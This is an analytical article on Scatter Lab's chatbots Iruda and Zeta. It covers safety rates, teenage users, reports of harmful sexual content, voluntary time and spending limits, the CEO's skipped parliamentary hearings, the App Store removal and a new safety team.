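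The company checked a random sample of Iruda's replies and judged 99.56% of them safe, against a target of 99%. At that rate, somebody who received 300 replies would see one or two unsafe ones on average. Asia Economy's report does not give the number of users or replies, or define "safe", and some of the unsafe replies may have been only mildly offensive. A random sample consists mostly of ordinary chat, so people who deliberately provoked the bot would presumably have received more unsafe replies. The company gave no comparable figure for Iruda 1.0, so the result doesn't show how much safer the new version was.

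### Kim's AI friend

At the launch, Kim said he wanted Iruda to become "an AI friend who helps everyone live a happy life", and not just a chatbot that talked well. The year before, he had told Chae that policy could reduce social and financial inequality to some extent, but could not give people relationships in which others accepted and encouraged them. He called this an "inequality of relationships" and thought AI could help. After the suspension, users had written to tell him how much they missed Iruda. One said it had wished them a happy birthday when even their parents had not. Kim said that continuing the work was his vocation.

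The letters are moving, and they are some evidence that Iruda comforted people. But they came from the users who missed it most, and they also show what happens when a company shuts down a chatbot that was somebody's only friend. Kim responded by building a better Iruda, which makes sense if the new one stays online. The October figures don't show whether it made anyone happier, since a lonely person who sends 300 messages in a day may be happy or miserable.

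Scatter Lab had tuned the new model for closeness by training it further on example conversations that build a relationship, a method it called "relationship point" fine-tuning. For example, when a user says she is bad at singing, Iruda tells her that she isn't going to be a singer anyway and should sing for fun. By late 2023, users were spending an average of about 16 minutes a day with Iruda.

Kim rejected critics' claim that misogynistic male developers had created an obedient young woman. Like Choi Yaeji before him, he pointed to the women on the development team. His response answers the accusation about motive but not Lee Jae-woong's objection to the female persona. The company kept that persona and later added a male one, Kang Daon, a 25-year-old art student.

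### Iruda after the relaunch

Business partners evidently thought the company had recovered. In April 2023 the mobile operator SK Telecom invested 15 billion won ($11.2 million) in Scatter Lab, about 145 times the regulator's penalty, and the two companies agreed to develop a conversational AI service together. That September, KISO (2023), a self-regulatory body for South Korea's internet industry, published what it described as the first chatbot ethics guideline from a private organisation. Scatter Lab sat on KISO's new-technology committee with Naver, Kakao and other chatbot makers. The guideline is voluntary, as is Scatter Lab's own checklist.

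It is unclear whether Iruda still operates. On its recruitment page, written after Zeta launched in spring 2024, Scatter Lab says the chatbot has had more than a billion conversations with about 2 million users "so far", a total that may include the first version. There appears to be no public announcement of a closure. By November 2026 the company's main news was about Zeta, the subject of Edaily's *스캐터랩, 대표 직속 안전 전담팀 신설…제타 이용자 보호 체계 강화* (2026).

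## Zeta and the dispute over its teenage users

Zeta is an app in which users invent characters and play out stories with them, while an AI model writes the characters' parts. Scatter Lab launched it on 1 April 2024, and it soon had far more users than Iruda, many of them teenagers. In October 2026, two parliamentary committees summoned Kim to answer questions about the app, but he attended neither hearing. By mid-November, the company had promised to limit teenagers' use, Zeta had disappeared from Apple's App Store, and Kim had taken charge of a new safety team.

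### Characters that users write

Scatter Lab wrote the persona of Iruda, a young woman, and every user talked to the same character. On Zeta, users write the characters and settings themselves. Each time a user sends a message, apps of this kind usually give a generative model the character's description, the setting and the story so far, and the model writes what happens next.

Suppose someone creates a character named Han, a gruff lighthouse keeper who is afraid of the sea, and opens the story during a storm. A user types that she is knocking at the door, soaked. The model might have Han open it, grumble about the puddle and throw her a towel. If another user typed that he had come to burn the lighthouse down, the same description would lead to a very different story.

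Zeta's stories were mostly text until 23 September 2026, when the company released a "visual novel mode". The characters' expressions and the backgrounds now change with the plot, as 이 (2026) describes in *스캐터랩 '제타', AI 캐릭터 대화 따라 표정·배경 바뀐다*, an article for the technology site ZDNet Korea. The AI draws new characters as they enter, and users can roll dice or pick from a list of choices. Users starting a new story can enter a description and a reference picture, from which the AI produces the character's image, facial expressions, backgrounds and an introduction.

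This makes Zeta harder to supervise than Iruda. The company can check Han's description before other users chat with him, but the description is harmless. Any trouble comes later, from what a user types and how the model answers. Word filters, which had already failed with Iruda, are even less useful for fiction, where "he locked the door behind her" could come from a ghost story or a scene of abuse.

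### Users, time and money

Zeta averaged 1.29 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, according to data from the market-data service Mobile Index cited by ZDNet Korea. That was the most of any character-chat app in South Korea. Scatter Lab also operates Zeta in Japan and the United States, and counted more than 13 million sign-ups worldwide by September 2026, including people who tried the app only once.

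The share of minors among Zeta's users is unclear. Asia Business Daily's *'Zeta' with AI Character Conversations Reaches 1 Million Users* reports that 87% of users were in their teens or twenties in October 2024, but that group includes adults up to 29. The headline of Moon (2025), *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*, puts the number of teenagers at 1 million. If that figure were exact, teenagers would make up more than three-quarters of the monthly users that Mobile Index counted the following year. That share is high but not implausible, since 85% of Iruda's early users were teenagers.

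Zeta's users spent an average of 130 minutes a day on the app in October 2024, about eight times what Iruda's users were spending in late 2023. In a job advertisement, Scatter Lab reported 500,000 weekly users, 300,000 daily users and an average of more than 12 hours of use a week for January 2025. If that average covers all the weekly users, they spent 6 million hours a week on the app over 2.1 million user-days, or about 2 hours 50 minutes each day they opened it. Jie (2025) reported in *Gen Z picks Zeta*, using data from the analytics firm Wiseapp Retail, that Zeta had overtaken ChatGPT as South Korea's most-used AI chatbot by November 2025. The ranking presumably measured time spent, because ChatGPT has many more users.

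Zeta sells subscriptions and in-app purchases, and users can sell each other outfits they design for characters. The app made Scatter Lab profitable within seven months of Zeta's launch. Financial News' *Scatter Lab, Achieves Profit for 3 Consecutive Quarters* (2025) put the company's latest quarterly sales at about 5.2 billion won (roughly $3.8 million), with an operating margin of 17%.

Japan soon became a large market as well. Digital Today (2026) reported that monthly revenue there passed 1.1 billion won in December 2025, and that the company expected more than 20 billion won from Japan in 2026. More than 200,000 people in Japan were using the app daily at the end of that month, so December revenue was roughly 5,500 won per daily user.

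### The concerns about minors

Politicians and journalists worry that teenagers will come across sexual or violent conversations and material about self-harm, become emotionally dependent on the characters, and spend too much money.

The most concrete evidence concerns the app's content. In April 2025, a reporter tried the app for Asia Business Daily's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults* and found that profanity and vulgar language were rampant. The headline quotes a line about a hidden camera in a locker room. The app had a minimum age of 14, whereas the services over which the PIPC penalised Scatter Lab in 2021 had none. One reporter's test shows that a new user could find such material without much effort, though not how often a typical 15-year-old encounters it.

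A more serious dispute followed in October 2026. According to Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026), Zeta had generated harmful sexual conversations involving characters who were minors. This overlaps with the concern about teenage users, but restricting their access would not solve it, because adults can also write sexual stories about children. Such stories are also hard to detect automatically, since a user can imply that a character is a minor by mentioning a school uniform or a maths test without giving an age.

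The evidence on dependence is weaker. Two or three hours a day is a lot, but teenagers also spend that long on games and videos, and the averages include adults. The data would also record the same 130 minutes for a girl who writes a long adventure with a character she invented and a boy who talks only to his AI girlfriend and has stopped seeing his friends, although they use Zeta very differently.

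### A story with the user as protagonist

Scatter Lab presents Zeta as entertainment. In a job advertisement, the company denies that Zeta is an AI character-chat app and calls it a new kind of content that can replace webtoons (comics published online) and web novels. On Zeta, the user is the protagonist and helps to write the story. In the summer of 2026, the company held a creators' contest in South Korea and Japan with 100 million won in prizes. 이 (2026), in *[ZD SW 투데이] 총상금 1억 '제타 글로벌 크리에이터 콘테스트' 개최 外*, lists five categories, including romance and relationships, mystery and thriller, and everyday drama. The judges included Maggie Kang, a director of *KPop Demon Hunters*.

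This view has some merit. Teenagers have long read about love, murder and despair, and few people think a violent scene makes a novel dangerous. One of Moon's interviewees suspected that women generally prefer text-based stories and write longer messages, which deepens their exchanges with the characters. These sound more like the habits of keen readers than of people looking for a substitute partner.

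But the comparison with webtoons also helps the critics. A publisher can read an episode before it appears and give it an age rating. Nobody can do this with a Zeta story, because it doesn't exist until the user plays it. A Zeta character can also answer the user, remember what she said about her day and tell her that he missed her, which a webtoon character can't do. Users who want a story and users who want company can use the same app, so calling it entertainment doesn't show which a particular teenager wants.

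Scatter Lab's in-house lawyer, Ha Joo-young, told Moon in 2025 that after Iruda the company "could not afford another mistake". She said it had built new anonymisation processes, brought in outside experts and redefined the product. Anonymisation addresses the privacy problem with the KakaoTalk messages, but it does little to protect a 15-year-old taking part in an unsuitable story.

### The safeguards

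In October 2024, the company used a keyword filter and a three-strikes policy for users who broke the rules, which was simpler than the abuse detection it had described for Iruda 2.0. 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] 韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다*, describes four protections in place two years later.

Zeta opens in a "safe mode", which restricts the kind of content that South Korea classifies as harmful to young people. An "unlimited mode" allows freer expression, but only for users who have proved they are adults in a separate identity check. This is much stronger than asking for a date of birth, though a teenager could still use an account that an adult had verified. Most teenagers will presumably stay in safe mode, so their protection depends mainly on how well its filter works. Scatter Lab published a safety rate for Iruda 2.0 before launching it. A similar figure for Zeta's safe mode, measured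 on stories that teenagers actually play, would be very useful.

When the app repeatedly detects language about suicide or self-harm, it directs the user to a professional counselling service. Requiring repetition makes some sense in an app full of fiction, where a wounded soldier in a story may say he wants to die without the user being in danger. But a user who mentions her own plans only once may get no referral, and the character may carry on with the scene.

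The screen also always shows a notice that the user is talking to an AI. This should prevent anyone from mistaking a character for a person, but it probably does less to prevent dependence, because people become attached to characters they know are artificial. The users who wrote to Kim about missing Iruda knew she was a chatbot.

### Kim's summonses and the new limits

South Korea's National Assembly holds a yearly audit in which its committees question officials and witnesses. In 2025, the science, ICT and broadcasting committee summoned Kim over concerns that Zeta exposed teenagers to sexual and violent conversations. The hearing broke down before anyone could question him.

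The same committee summoned him again for 12 October 2026 over the risks of AI chatbots, and the education committee called him for 23 October. He missed both. ZDNet Korea reported that he cited travel abroad each time and that the second trip was to a forum in Japan. A company official said Kim had planned that trip in advance and his absence was unavoidable.

That may well be true, and Japan matters a great deal to the company. But ZDNet Korea reported on 22 September that Kim would appear at the audit, so he had nearly three weeks' notice before the first hearing and a month's notice before the second. By then he had been summoned three times in two years, and no committee had heard him answer a question about Zeta.

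On the day of the first hearing, Scatter Lab announced that it would limit teenagers to three hours of use a day and 100,000 won (roughly $70) of spending a month. Edaily had reported the limits the day before, along with a system to block harmful conversations, and said the limits would apply to users aged 19 and under. The app will suggest a break as a user approaches the time limit and end the session when they reach it. Scatter Lab said it had studied other digital services and consulted ministries and the industry. It promised to introduce the limits by the end of 2026, and ZDNet Korea still described them as plans on 21 October.

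In the announcement, Kim said that because Zeta makes the user the protagonist of the story, it was important for teenagers to be able to enjoy it safely. He promised to take an active part in discussions with the government and the industry on protecting users. A committee was due to discuss the same issue that day.

The three-hour daily limit is only slightly above the 2 hours 50 minutes that the company's own figures imply for an average day of use in early 2025. If teenagers use Zeta about as much as everyone else, many of them would reach the limit on some days. But a teenager could still spend 21 hours a week on the app, and time is a crude measure of harm because a bad conversation can take ten minutes.

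The spending limit will probably affect far fewer people, because it is about 18 times the average monthly revenue per daily user in Japan. It would let a teenager spend 1.2 million won a year, but it does protect families from very large bills.

A rival company, Wrtn Technologies, had announced the same two limits the month before for its own character-chat app, Crack. Wrtn plans to apply the policy from early 2027 and to let teenagers exceed the limits if a guardian verifies their identity and consents. The matching limits remove one reason for a teenager to switch between the apps, but she could still use each for three hours.

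These measures are voluntary. ZDNet Korea headlines in July and September 2026 described South Korea as lacking safeguards for teenagers absorbed in AI chatbots, then reported a first step towards legislation to protect them.

### Virtual performers' likenesses

Letting users write the characters also exposes Scatter Lab to complaints from the owners of existing characters. The Japanese company ANYCOLOR manages Nijisanji, a group of VTubers, who perform online as animated characters. In October 2026 it reportedly warned Zeta about using its performers' likenesses without permission. This claim comes from DoNews' *AI聊天平台Zeta陷VTuber版权争议* (2026), which the Chinese news site labels as machine-written, so it needs caution.

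According to DoNews, Zeta said it would take down infringing content but did not say how much or by when, and characters based on other agencies' performers were still easy to find. DoNews also reported that advertisements for Zeta on the Japanese art site Pixiv had used a Nijisanji performer's image without permission. If that is right, the advertisements are harder to excuse than the characters, because a company normally approves its own advertising but can say it did not know what one of its millions of users had uploaded.

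### The App Store halt

On 7 November 2026, Scatter Lab announced that new users could no longer download Zeta from Apple's App Store. People who had already downloaded the app could keep using it or reinstall it from their purchase history, and new users could use the web version. Two days later, the company added that in-app purchases and subscription renewals still worked. The halt therefore threatened Zeta's growth more than its existing income.

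Apple had just tightened its rules. On 16 October, it revised its review guidelines to make clear that developers must prevent and remove AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented, and that it may remove apps whose developers fail to do so. In early November, it announced that its age-rating questions would also cover romantic or sexual exchanges with virtual companions. Apps offering such exchanges need a rating of at least 18. The new questions were due to start on 16 November, and developers had to answer them by 12 January 2027.

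ZDNet Korea thought these changes had probably played some part, but neither Apple nor Scatter Lab has confirmed a cause. Scatter Lab said only that Zeta had come down from the store and that it was in talks with Apple. Other character-chat apps, including PolyBuzz, Tipsy Chat and Chai, disappeared from the store in several countries at about the same time, which suggests a wider policy.

The dates of the removals don't quite match the rule changes, though. Zeta disappeared before the new age-rating questions took effect, and PolyBuzz reportedly disappeared on 15 October, a day before Apple revised its guidelines. Wrtn's three character-chat apps, including Crack, stayed available, so Apple had not removed the whole category in South Korea. The October rule could matter to Zeta because its visual novel mode generates pictures, but there is no public evidence that Apple found forbidden images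 there.

Apple's age-rating rule is awkward for Zeta, which admits 14-year-olds and has a contest category for romance. If Apple treats Zeta's love stories as romantic exchanges with a virtual companion, Scatter Lab will have to accept an adult rating or remove romance from the iPhone app. Apple doesn't control the web version, so a strict rating could send teenagers there.

By 11 November, Scatter Lab had not said when the app would return, and there appears to have been no public announcement since then that downloads have resumed.

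### The safety team

On 17 November, Scatter Lab announced a safety team led directly by Kim, covering Zeta's policy, technology and operations. Kim has the authority to delay a feature or give up revenue to protect users, but is also responsible for the company's growth. These duties can conflict over measures such as the time limit, which affects the app's keenest teenage users most.

Kim now shares the post of chief executive with Park Se-woong, according to Edaily, which uses a Korean term for executives who can each represent the company alone. It is unclear when Park took the post or how the two divide the work, except that Kim is responsible for the safety team.
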